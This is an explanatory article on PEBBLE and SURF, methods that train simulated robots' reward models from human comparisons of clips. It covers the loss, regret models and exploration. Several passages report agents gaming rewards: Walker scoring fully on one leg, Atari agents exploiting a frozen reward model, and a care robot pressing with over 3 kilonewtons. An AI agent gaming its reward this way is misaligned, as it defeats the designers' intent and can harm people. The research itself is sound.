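# PEBBLE and SURF: Training Robot Reward Models from Few Human Comparisons

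## Learning a robot's reward from comparisons

PEBBLE and SURF are two methods for teaching a simulated robot a task by showing someone pairs of short clips of its behaviour and asking which clip is better. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) introduced PEBBLE, and Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) extended it with SURF. Both are forms of preference-based reinforcement learning, and both are designed to need fewer questions because human answers are the expensive part of training.

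Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each time step an agent, here the program that controls the robot, receives a state (a list of numbers such as joint positions and speeds) and picks an action (how hard to drive each motor, say). The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, which in this work is a neural network. After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number, and moves on to the next state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

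$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. PEBBLE uses 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

Nothing in this scheme except the reward tells the agent what the task is. Somebody has to supply it, normally by writing a formula.

### Why rewards are hard to write

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward formula has to use the robot's sensor readings, and it is not obvious how to define a clean table in those terms. A sparse reward, given only on completion, is one option, but an untrained robot almost never completes the task, so it gets little to learn from. Rewarding partial progress requires a way to measure it. Lee and colleagues list the equipment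 roboticists have resorted to: accelerometers to detect an opening door, thermal cameras to detect pouring, and motion capture to track objects.

Hand-written rewards can fail even in simulation, where every position is known exactly. Meta-World is a suite of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Its designers first wrote a reward for picking up an object and placing it past a wall, as a fixed sequence of six moves, and adapted it to other tasks by deleting steps. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) recounts that for some tasks, optimising the adapted reward never gave a policy with a high success rate. The designers then wrote 50 mostly separate formulas. With those, a standard learning algorithm reached roughly 90% success on at least 45 of the tasks.

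An agent can maximise its reward without behaving as the designer intended. In *DeepMind Control Suite*, Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) warned that it is easy to design a task that agents can solve by "cheats". They ran a variety of learning agents on every task in their suite and revised the designs until they were satisfied that agents could not exploit the physics. One of the tasks, which is to make a two-legged figure called Walker walk, rewards an upright torso and forward speed. Lee and colleagues found that an agent could earn the maximum score on it while walking on one leg. They trained Walker to use both legs with 200 comparisons from a human trainer.

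Language models now write much of this reward code, revising it after seeing how a policy trained on it behaves. *RDA* (2026), which presents one such system, shows a human-designed reward under which a humanoid robot reaches a box but fails to deliver it, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that machine-written rewards typically far surpass human-written ones. But a high score still doesn't guarantee the intended behavior. In that study's humanoid walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters (two of the authors) judged all nine unnatural. Two scripted policies did about as well by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place. In a simulated care task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm at one point with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause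 severe pain.

### Why people compare clips instead of scoring them

One way to show a robot that its gait is wrong is to demonstrate the right one, but people struggle to control a body with many joints and a non-human shape, as Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. Scoring clips of the robot's movement doesn't require that skill, but people score inconsistently. Some judges are stricter than others, and the same judge's standards drift over time.

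Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured the difference in seven experiments on a crowdsourcing platform, with 100 people in each. They assigned each person at random either to estimate numbers or to pick the larger of two items, then converted the estimates into rankings so that they could count errors on the same footing. Comparing gave fewer errors and took less time in all seven. Five of the tasks had a known right answer:

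| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

A drawback of comparisons is that each one yields at most one bit of information, whereas a score between 0 and 100 can yield several. Shah and colleagues show mathematically that comparisons give the better final estimate only when the error in the comparisons is low enough.

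Circles and spelling are also a long way from robots. For robot clips the evidence is thinner but points the same way. Christiano and colleagues report that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, without putting a number on it. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rated runs of simulated robots, and they frequently gave different ratings to runs with comparable returns. (The policies trained on those ratings still came out only slightly worse than policies trained on simulated ones, so scoring is far from hopeless.)

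Comparisons can also work better than numerical scores even when the scores contain no human error. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues gave their system the exact total reward of each clip and trained a network to predict it. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than predicting comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much that the totals are hard to fit.

### From Christiano's method to PEBBLE

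Earlier systems had also learned from preferences, but mostly on small problems or with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to neural networks, and PEBBLE and SURF build on their framework. A teacher compares two segments, which are short runs of consecutive states and actions shown as clips of one to two seconds. Each request for a comparison is called a query. The teacher may pick either clip, call them equal, or decline to compare them. A second neural network, the reward model, predicts a reward for each state and action, and is trained to give higher totals to the segments that the teacher preferred. The policy then learns from the predicted reward as if it were a real one.

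With 700 human queries per task, learning the reward from comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Contractors answered the average query in three to five seconds. Teaching a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward formula existed, took 900 queries and less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy learning algorithms, which tolerate a changing reward better than off-policy algorithms but need much more experience. An on-policy algorithm learns only from what the current policy has just done, then discards it. An off-policy algorithm keeps past transitions (a state, the action taken, the reward, and the next state) in a replay buffer and learns from them many times. However, the reward model changes whenever new answers arrive, which leaves the rewards in the buffer out of date.

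Lee and colleagues argue that this choice makes more work for the teacher, since an agent that needs more experience also needs supervision for longer. Christiano's team had been less worried. They estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost about $36 in minimum-wage labour, compared with about $25 for computing, and concluded that further savings would already bring diminishing returns. But that estimate covers one game, with clips that anyone can judge, and five hours of comparing clips per task is still a lot for a person who wants to teach a robot many things.

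In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) also tried to reduce the human time required, by adding demonstrations. Their agent first imitated an expert player, so that the first clips already showed behavior worth judging, and then improved through comparisons. This typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. The method was tested on nine Atari games, but a robot task may have no expert to imitate, so Lee and colleagues looked for a method without demonstrations.

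The agent in the Atari work by Ibarz and colleagues was already off-policy, and its replay buffer held no rewards because the reward model computed them from the stored observations. PEBBLE claims to show "for the first time" that unsupervised pretraining and off-policy learning make this kind of training more efficient. Since preference learning had already been run off-policy, the new contributions are the combination of the two methods and the measured savings. Ibarz and colleagues also tried semi-supervised training of the reward model, the family of techniques to which SURF belongs, and got no significant improvement.

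Recent papers still use the two-clip question. In *CRED* (2026), researchers learned rewards from participants' preferences and ran them on physical robots. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) asks a vision-language model, instead of a person, to compare two videos of a robot and answer A, B or tie.

### The test tasks and the scripted teacher

PEBBLE and SURF share their test tasks, which come from two suites that run on the MuJoCo physics simulator. The DeepMind Control Suite supplies locomotion: Walker has to walk, a two-legged runner called Cheetah has to run, and Quadruped, a four-legged body that joined the suite after the 2018 paper, has to walk. Cheetah's reward shows how simple such formulas can be. It rises in proportion to forward speed *v*, in metres per second, and stops rising at 10:

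$$r(v) = \max(0, \min(v/10, 1))$$

The suite's standard tasks give a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and an evaluation episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a perfect score is about 1,000.

The manipulation tasks come from *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), in which a simulated Sawyer arm works at a table. The state is a list of 39 numbers: the position of the hand, how far the gripper is open, the positions and orientations of up to two objects, the same measurements one step earlier, and the goal. An action is four numbers, three to move the hand and one for the gripper. The reward adds up components for reaching, grasping and placing, and reaches 10 when the arm has solved the task. PEBBLE and SURF each use six of Meta-World's 50 tasks, such as opening a window or a drawer, and measure how often the arm succeeds.

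In most of these experiments, a scripted teacher answers the queries instead of a person. This program adds up the task's true reward over each segment and picks the segment with the higher total. The agent sees the answers but never the reward. Researchers can therefore measure success exactly, by the true return, and repeat each training run, five times for SURF and ten for PEBBLE. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based methods, call reliance on real human input prohibitive for quick evaluation. The true reward also provides a natural ceiling for both methods, which is the performance of an agent that receives it directly. The aim is to come close to that ceiling with few queries.

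The drawback is that the true reward in these tests is the kind of hand-written formula the methods are meant to replace. A scripted teacher for Walker would rate the one-legged gait as perfect. People judge differently, sometimes for the better. On Christiano's robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, except on one task where they did clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright. In the Atari study, human answers did clearly worse than scripted ones in three games and better in one. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a study in which five volunteers could see both segments' true returns as they chose. For some pairs, most of them still preferred the segment with the lower return because the other looked clumsy or indirect.

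PEBBLE's authors did run trials with human teachers, including the two-legged Walker, but the teachers were the authors themselves.

### The loop

Both methods go through the same steps in the same order.

1. **Explore.** Before anyone answers a question, the agent practises with an intrinsic reward, one that it computes for itself and that pays for reaching unfamiliar states. PEBBLE added this step. In Christiano's method the first clips came from an untrained policy, and random twitching gives a teacher little to judge.
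2. **Ask.** The program picks pairs of segments from the agent's experience and the teacher says which is better. This comes from Christiano's method.
3. **Fit the reward model.** The reward model trains on all the answers so far. SURF makes its changes here: it also trains on pairs that no teacher has judged, using labels that the reward model itself supplies, and on shortened versions of the clips.
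4. **Relabel.** The new reward model recomputes the reward of every transition in the replay buffer, so that old experience agrees with the latest answers. PEBBLE added this step.
5. **Improve the policy.** The agent acts, stores what happened, and learns from random samples of the buffer. PEBBLE uses an off-policy algorithm called soft actor-critic where Christiano's robots used an on-policy one.
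6. **Repeat** from step 2 until the feedback budget, the total number of queries allowed, runs out.

Spreading the questions over training lets the teacher correct the reward model as the agent's behaviour changes. When Christiano and colleagues asked all the questions at the start on the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never tried to score, so the rallies went on without end. The reward model had been trained only on clips of early, clumsy play and had captured only part of the goal. Ibarz and colleagues froze a finished reward model and trained a fresh agent on it. In three games the predicted reward climbed while the actual score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour to which the model gave too much reward. When the questions continue during training, such behaviour soon appears in the clips and the teacher can mark it down.

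SURF changes only the third step, so it can be added to any method that learns a reward from comparisons. Park and colleagues added it to PEBBLE, the strongest such method at the time, and left PEBBLE's exploration, relabelling and policy learning unchanged.

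## The cross-entropy preference loss

The reward model assigns a number to each state and action, but the teacher only chooses between two clips. PEBBLE and SURF therefore use a formula from Christiano's method to turn the predicted rewards into a probability that the teacher prefers a given clip. The cross-entropy loss is a penalty that grows the further this probability is from the teacher's answer. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average penalty.

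### From predicted rewards to a loss

Call the two segments σ⁰ and σ¹, and suppose each lasts *H* steps. The calculation starts by adding up the predicted rewards over each segment:

$$S^i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \hat{r}_\psi(s_t^i, a_t^i)$$

Here r̂ is the reward model and ψ denotes its network weights. The sum has no discount factor, so a stumble counts the same at the start of a clip as at the end. Christiano and colleagues note that this assumes the teacher is indifferent to when things happen within the clip, and that discounting would also have been reasonable.

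The reward gap is the difference between the two sums, Δ = S¹ − S⁰. It is positive when the model rates σ¹ higher. The preference predictor converts the gap into a probability:

$$P_\psi[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{e^{S^1}}{e^{S^0} + e^{S^1}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

The PEBBLE and SURF papers both use the left-hand form. Dividing its top and bottom by the exponential of S¹ gives the right-hand form, which is the logistic function of the gap. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, and 5 gives 0.993.

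This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the difference in points between two players predicting how likely one is to beat the other. The model assumes that a teacher chooses almost at random between two nearly equal clips but almost never errs when comparing a good clip with a terrible one.

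What remains is to compare the probability with the teacher's label. Lee and colleagues write the label as a pair of numbers, y = (y(0), y(1)). It is (1, 0) if the teacher prefers σ⁰ and (0, 1) if the teacher prefers σ¹. Let *p₀* and *p₁* be the predicted probabilities that the teacher prefers σ⁰ and σ¹. For one labelled pair, PEBBLE's loss is

$$L = -y(0) \log p_0 - y(1) \log p_1$$

Park and colleagues use a single number instead, with y = 0 for σ⁰ and y = 1 for σ¹. Write *P* for *p₁*, the predicted probability that the teacher prefers σ¹, so that *p₀* is 1 − *P*. SURF's loss is then

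$$L = -\big[\, y \log P + (1-y) \log (1-P) \,\big]$$

The PEBBLE and SURF formulas define the same loss. The two parts of PEBBLE's label always add up to 1, so writing *y* for y(1) and 1 − y for y(0) turns PEBBLE's formula into SURF's. A tie is (0.5, 0.5) in PEBBLE's notation and 0.5 in SURF's. SURF adds a second term for pairs that no teacher has judged, and uses the same formula for it.

When the teacher makes a clear choice, one of the two terms is zero, so the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the clip the teacher chose.

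Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 0.8 for σ¹ and 0.2 for σ⁰. The gap is 0.6, so the predictor gives a probability of about 0.646 that the teacher prefers σ¹. The loss is −log 0.646, or about 0.44, if the teacher prefers σ¹, and −log 0.354, or about 1.04, if the teacher prefers σ⁰. A model that has learned nothing and gives every pair a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of about 0.69 whatever the teacher chose, so 0.69 is a useful benchmark.

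### How one answer changes the rewards

Training reduces the loss by following its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each quantity in the model changes. With *P* again the predicted probability that the teacher prefers σ¹, the gradient with respect to the gap is the product of two factors, the slope of the loss in *P* and the slope of the logistic function:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta} = \frac{P - y}{P(1-P)} \times P(1-P) = P - y$$

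The result is the prediction minus the label. In the example it is 0.646 − 1 = −0.354 if the teacher prefers σ¹, and 0.646 if the teacher prefers σ⁰. Training moves against the gradient, so a preference for σ¹ widens the gap and a preference for σ⁰ narrows it. The second effect is nearly twice as strong because the prediction was further from the label. A correct prediction of 0.99 would give a gradient of only −0.01, so pairs on which the model already agrees confidently with the teacher contribute very little.

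The gap is a plain sum, so every step of a clip receives the same share:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{r}_\psi(s_t^1, a_t^1)} = P - y \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{r}_\psi(s_t^0, a_t^0)} = -(P - y)$$

Neither expression depends on *t*. With 50-step clips, one answer pushes the predicted reward up at 50 steps and down at 50 others, all equally strongly. One network with shared weights produces all 100 rewards, so the model can't adjust them separately. An update also changes the predicted reward of similar states and actions that appeared in neither clip, which is how a few hundred answers can shape the reward for millions of steps.

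### What the answers leave open

Adding the same constant *c* to every predicted reward doesn't change the loss when the two clips are equally long, because both sums rise by *Hc* and the gap between them stays the same. If the clips had different lengths, the gap would shift by *c* times the difference in length, and length alone could determine which clip had the higher sum. Park and colleagues therefore keep the two clips in a pair equal in length when they shorten them.

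Whether the missing constant matters depends on how the task ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so its best policy is to reach the goal as quickly as possible. If 2 is added to every reward, the agent gains 1 point per step, and its best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Both reward functions fit the teacher's answers equally well. In Knox and colleagues' experiments on grid worlds that end at a goal, learning from summed rewards failed catastrophically until they added a workaround.

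If all episodes have the same length, the constant adds the same amount to every return, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Control Suite episodes all have the same length, so PEBBLE and SURF avoid the problem there. Christiano and colleagues also rescaled the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread, because the comparisons didn't determine the rewards' level.

A single comparison also doesn't show which part of a clip made the teacher prefer it. If a two-step clip's predicted rewards add up to 0.6, the loss is the same whether they are 0.3 and 0.3 or 1.0 and −0.4. If Walker strides well for 45 steps and trips in the last five, and the teacher still prefers that clip, the update raises the predicted reward for tripping along with everything else. The model can correct this only through other comparisons in which clips with trips lose.

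Longer clips have worked better in experiments, although the reasoning above suggests using very short ones. On Quadruped, Lee and colleagues found that the agent learned more from comparisons of longer segments than from comparisons of single steps, which they think is because longer segments give more context. Christiano and colleagues found that people compare short clips almost as quickly as single states, and that the answers are significantly more helpful. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) present a method that learns a policy from segment comparisons without a reward model, and find in theory and in a small experiment that segments can be too short or too long. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories, even though this makes credit assignment harder.

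Another option is to weight steps differently. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes Preference Transformer, a model that learns a weight for each step so that a few critical moments can decide a comparison. PEBBLE and SURF use an unweighted sum, which counts every step equally.

Error-free answers can fail to show how large the differences in reward are. Knox and colleagues prove this with a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that either wins some prize or loses 10, with equal odds. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. But a teacher who always picks the higher total will rank winning above the safe action, and the safe action above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so no number of these answers can show whether to gamble. They also construct an example that involves no chance. A teacher who makes more mistakes when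 the two totals are close provides more information, because the error rate shows how close they are. The scripted teacher in most PEBBLE and SURF experiments gives error-free answers.

### The reward model and its output limit

The network is small, with three layers of 256 units. Its input is one state and one action, which total 43 numbers for a Meta-World task. PEBBLE and SURF each train an ensemble of three such networks on the loss above. Lee and colleagues chose an ensemble to make reward learning more stable, and the differences between the networks' predictions also help determine which clips to show the teacher.

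Each network ends with a hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, which confines the predicted reward to the range from −1 to 1. A limit is useful because the loss never reaches zero. When the prediction is correct, the loss equals log(1 + e^−Δ), which keeps shrinking as the gap Δ grows, so training on a perfectly consistent teacher's labels would otherwise push the predicted rewards apart without end. Tanh also multiplies the gradient by 1 − r̂² on its way to the weights, so a predicted reward of 0.9 passes on only about a fifth of the gradient that a reward of 0 would.

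The limit on each reward also limits the gap. With *H* steps, each sum lies between −*H* and *H*, so

$$|\Delta| \le 2H \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_\psi \le \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2H}}$$

For one-step clips the gap can't exceed 2, so the probability can't exceed about 0.88. Even if the model ranked every pair correctly, its loss would never fall below about 0.13, and the gradient would keep pushing the better state towards 1 and the worse one towards −1. Good and excellent states could end up with similar rewards near 1. This may partly explain why single-step comparisons did badly on Quadruped, although Lee and colleagues don't suggest it.

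The limit hardly matters at the segment lengths the two methods normally use. PEBBLE's segments have 50 steps in the locomotion tasks and 10 in Meta-World, which allows gaps of up to 100 and 20, respectively. A probability of 0.99 requires a gap of about 4.6, which is an average difference of 0.09 per step in a 50-step pair and 0.46 in a 10-step pair.

### Whether people judge by summed reward

The loss depends on the assumption that teachers prefer the clip with more reward. Knox and colleagues dispute this with an example of two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip contains more reward, because the scrape is penalized and the crash still lies ahead, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

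They propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. To define it, let V\*(s) be the return that an agent can expect from state *s* if it acts optimally, and let Q\*(s, a) be the return it can expect if it first takes action *a* and acts optimally from then on. Then

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \big]$$

Each action adds V\* − Q\* to regret, which is zero for an optimal action and positive for a worse one. The negative of this term, Q\* − V\*, is the optimal advantage A\*. The regret model uses the same logistic function and cross-entropy loss, but replaces the sum of rewards with the sum of advantages.

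To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. The reward was 50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and −1 or −2 for each move, with small changes for coins and roadblocks. The workers then compared short paths. Excluding people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The summed-reward model had a loss of 0.62 on these preferences and the regret model had 0.57, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. Neither model predicted individual choices well, but the regret model improved on chance by 0.12 and the summed-reward model by only 0.07.

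For anyone who wants to ask fewer questions, the more important result is that the regret model learned better from a small number of answers. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, it produced near-optimal deliveries more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always produced them. The data somewhat favoured the summed-reward model, because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help it. Without that batch, the summed-reward model performed worse than random behaviour.

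A delivery game whose costs the players have memorised is very different from the task of judging a robot's gait. But the tests of PEBBLE and SURF with a scripted teacher can't resolve the objection, because that teacher is programmed to judge by summed reward.

### Contrastive Preference Learning

Using regret in PEBBLE's loop would take a lot of computation. V\* and Q\* describe optimal behaviour under the current reward model, so every change to the reward model would require solving the reinforcement learning problem again. Knox and colleagues avoided this with an approximation that needs the reward to be a weighted sum of known features.

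Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, found a way to use regret without a reward model at all. They start from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the framework behind soft actor-critic, in which an agent earns reward and also a bonus for keeping its actions varied. In this framework the optimal policy π\* and the optimal advantage determine each other, with α setting the size of the bonus:

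$$A^*(s, a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The regret model needs a sum of advantages, and this equation allows the log-probabilities of the policy to take their place. Write σ⁺ for the segment the teacher preferred and σ⁻ for the other. The loss becomes

$$L_{\text{CPL}} = -\log \text{logistic}\Big( \sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \sum_{\sigma^-} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \Big)$$

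This is still the cross-entropy loss, but it trains the policy directly. Training makes the actions in preferred clips more likely relative to those in rejected clips, with no trial and error afterwards. The undetermined constant disappears because the probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1. But with limited data, many policies fit the answers equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has tried, so Hejna and colleagues add a term that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

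Contrastive Preference Learning was tested on six Meta-World tasks, using 64-step segments from partly trained policies. With one comparison for every two segments, it did better on five of the six tasks than a method that first learns a reward model. When the input was camera images instead of positions, the two methods were roughly level on most tasks, but Contrastive Preference Learning trained 1.6 times faster and needed less than a quarter of the parameters. The labels came from a program that judged by regret, so these tests favour the regret assumption in the same way that PEBBLE's tests favour the summed-reward assumption.

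Results were mixed when Hejna and colleagues used real human labels, taken from existing sets of 100 or 500 preferences over recorded robot motion. Their method beat the reward-model method by 109 to 89 on one set for a one-legged hopper, but lost by 48 to 72 on one set for a walker. They suspect that the walker labels didn't follow regret, because a single person had produced them using rules planned in advance.

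Contrastive Preference Learning also solves a somewhat different problem. It learned from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, whereas PEBBLE is built around collecting human preferences during training. Hejna and colleagues leave a version of their method that does this to future work.

### The case for the simpler model

Summed reward may work even if people judge by regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that both models pass a sum of per-step numbers through the same logistic function. If the teacher's choices follow regret, a network trained on the summed-reward loss will learn something close to the optimal advantage, which the algorithm will treat as a reward. An agent that maximises this reward still learns an optimal policy, since the best action in every state earns 0 and all others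 earn less. It may even learn faster, because the immediate reward shows which action is best.

This holds exactly only for a perfect estimate. In practice, the estimate for the best action in some states will be slightly above 0. If these errors let the agent return to where it started with a positive total, it may go round in circles instead of finishing the task. Knox and colleagues conclude that the wrong assumption does little harm once this problem is fixed, though acting directly on the advantages would be simpler. Their experiments again used grid worlds. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) accepts the argument that summed reward leads to an equivalent optimal policy, but uses Contrastive Preference Learning to avoid the difficulties of reinforcement learning.

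Researchers can also change the teacher instead of the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people to compare clips by total reward or by regret, and in both cases their answers moved towards the model they had learned. When the participants switched to a new game, only the training in total reward carried over. Those trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule, which suggests that the regret rule is harder to apply. In the original game, though, the reward functions learned from people trained in total reward performed comparatively poorly.

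Recent papers are more sceptical of summed reward but don't agree on a replacement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* avoids it even for simulated teachers, arguing that the resulting labels don't match human judgement. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on Contrastive Preference Learning, and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to text. But *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) argues that existing regret methods treat every clip as if an optimal policy had produced it, and proposes accounting for the policy that actually did.

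Assmus and colleagues raise the more basic problem that a teacher may not know what optimal behaviour looks like. Their model adds the reward within the clip to an estimate of the reward the same policy would earn afterwards. This explains why someone would prefer a robot moving towards its goal to one moving away, even if both are equally far from it on average. The teacher needs only a rough idea of how the robot will carry on and doesn't have to know the best way to walk.

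## Exploring before the first question

PEBBLE's agent explores on its own for about 10,000 steps before the teacher sees any clips. This uses some simulation but no human time.

### Why the first clips teach so little

An untrained policy picks its actions more or less at random. Lee and colleagues point out that it therefore visits few states and produces no coherent behaviour, so its clips are hard for a person to compare. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, recorded the true reward that random actions earn. For Cheetah, it never rose above about 0.007 per step, which the task's formula converts to a speed of about 7 centimetres per second. A person asked which of two such clips showed better running would mostly be guessing.

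Even a correct answer would teach the reward model little. The gradient for the network's weights ψ is a difference between two sums, one for each clip:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \psi} = (P - y)\Big[\sum_t \frac{\partial \hat{r}_\psi(s_t^1, a_t^1)}{\partial \psi} - \sum_t \frac{\partial \hat{r}_\psi(s_t^0, a_t^0)}{\partial \psi}\Big]$$

If the two clips contain nearly the same states and actions, their sums nearly cancel, so the reward model's weights hardly change, whichever clip the teacher chose.

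A scripted teacher can rank two clips whose total rewards differ only in the fourth decimal place, so experiments with scripted teachers may understate how much a person benefits from better early clips.

### Rewarding unfamiliar states

PEBBLE's exploration aims to spread the agent's visits over as many different states as possible. The measure of spread is the state entropy,

$$\mathcal{H}(s) = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(s)]$$

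where p(s) is the probability density of state *s* among the states the agent visits. If a single state variable is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width *w*, its density is 1/w and its entropy is log *w*. Doubling the range adds log 2, or about 0.69.

For a robot with dozens of state variables, p is unknown, but the distances between visited states give an estimate. Take one of *N* visited states, *sᵢ*, and draw a ball around it that just reaches its *k*-th nearest neighbour, at distance *dᵢ*. The ball holds about *k* of the *N* states, so the density near *sᵢ* is roughly k/N divided by the ball's volume. In *q* dimensions that volume is a constant *c* times *dᵢ* to the power *q* (the constant is 2 on a line and π in a plane). This gives

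$$-\log p(s_i) \approx \log \frac{N c\, d_i^{\,q}}{k} = q \log d_i + \log \frac{N c}{k}$$

The last term is the same for every state, and so is a small correction that the full estimator adds. With *N* and *k* fixed, the estimated entropy therefore rises and falls with the average of log *dᵢ*. PEBBLE drops everything else and uses one state's share of that average as its reward:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

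Here *sₜᵏ* is the *k*-th nearest neighbour of *sₜ* among all the states in the replay buffer, and the bars denote ordinary straight-line distance.

Suppose the state is a single number, the buffer holds 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0, and *k* is 1:

| State | Nearest other state | Distance | Intrinsic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| 0.1 | 0 or 0.2 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
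| 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.59 |

The isolated state has a much higher reward than the three in the cluster, so training steers the policy towards it. The reward for that region falls as the agent returns. A visit to 1.9 would receive only −2.30, because 2.0 is now just 0.1 away. With *k* = 2, the same visit would receive 0.53, because the second-nearest neighbour, 0.2, is 1.7 away. A larger *k* therefore lets the agent visit a new region several times before the reward there drops sharply.

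Lee and colleagues divide the intrinsic reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation. In the example, the standard deviation is about 1.25, so the rewards become 0.47 and −1.84. This keeps the reward on a similar scale across robots and stages of exploration. The scale matters because soft actor-critic adds a bonus for varied actions to the reward, and if the reward were too small, the agent would mainly pursue the bonus.

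### What the agent takes into the first round of questions

The exploration phase trains the networks for the policy and the value function, the part of soft actor-critic that predicts future reward. It also fills the replay buffer with 10,000 transitions. It doesn't train the reward model, which starts from random weights and learns only from the teacher's answers.

In the published pseudocode, the exploration phase passes on only the buffer and the policy. The policy produces varied movements, and the buffer records where they led and supplies the first clips. A value function trained to predict future novelty has limited use once the task changes. The first trained reward model also replaces the novelty rewards in the buffer when it relabels the stored transitions.

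In the Control Suite, 10,000 steps are ten episodes, or half the interval between two rounds of questions. Lee and colleagues include these steps in all their learning curves, so PEBBLE's exploration counts toward its total steps when they compare it with other methods.

### Adding the same practice to an on-policy method

Lee and colleagues also added this exploratory pretraining to Preference PPO, their version of Christiano's method. Preference PPO learns a reward from comparisons in the same way but trains the policy with proximal policy optimisation, an on-policy algorithm. Pretraining improved its performance on Quadruped and Walker, but they report no such gain on Cheetah.

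Preference PPO discards old transitions, so its gain from pretraining can't have come from repeatedly training its policy on the exploration data. The gain must have come from a better starting policy, better first clips or both, and the experiment doesn't separate them. PEBBLE can also reuse the exploration data. On Quadruped, pretraining also improved PEBBLE beyond the gain from relabelling.

In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues gave the same kind of pretraining to every method, including the agents that received the true reward. PEBBLE explored for 10,000 steps and Preference PPO for 32,000. PEBBLE still did better than Preference PPO in most environments, so pretraining accounts for only part of its advantage.

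Half of the original argument was that people would find the clips easier to judge after exploration. This is plausible, but the PEBBLE experiments didn't test it.

### Where novelty can mislead

Straight-line distance treats all state variables alike, whatever their units. A robot's state might consist of a drawer's position in metres and a joint's speed in radians per second. If the nearest stored state differs only in speed, by 1, then also moving the drawer by 0.2 metres raises the distance from 1 to 1.02 and adds 0.02 to the intrinsic reward. Increasing the speed difference from 1 to 2 instead adds 0.69. The agent would learn to shake its joint and leave the drawer alone. Dividing the reward by its standard deviation wouldn't help, because that rescales both gains equally.

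Variables unrelated to the task cause the same problem if they vary a lot. Both problems follow from the formula, but Lee and colleagues didn't test either. The unweighted distance did work well enough on PEBBLE's benchmark tasks.

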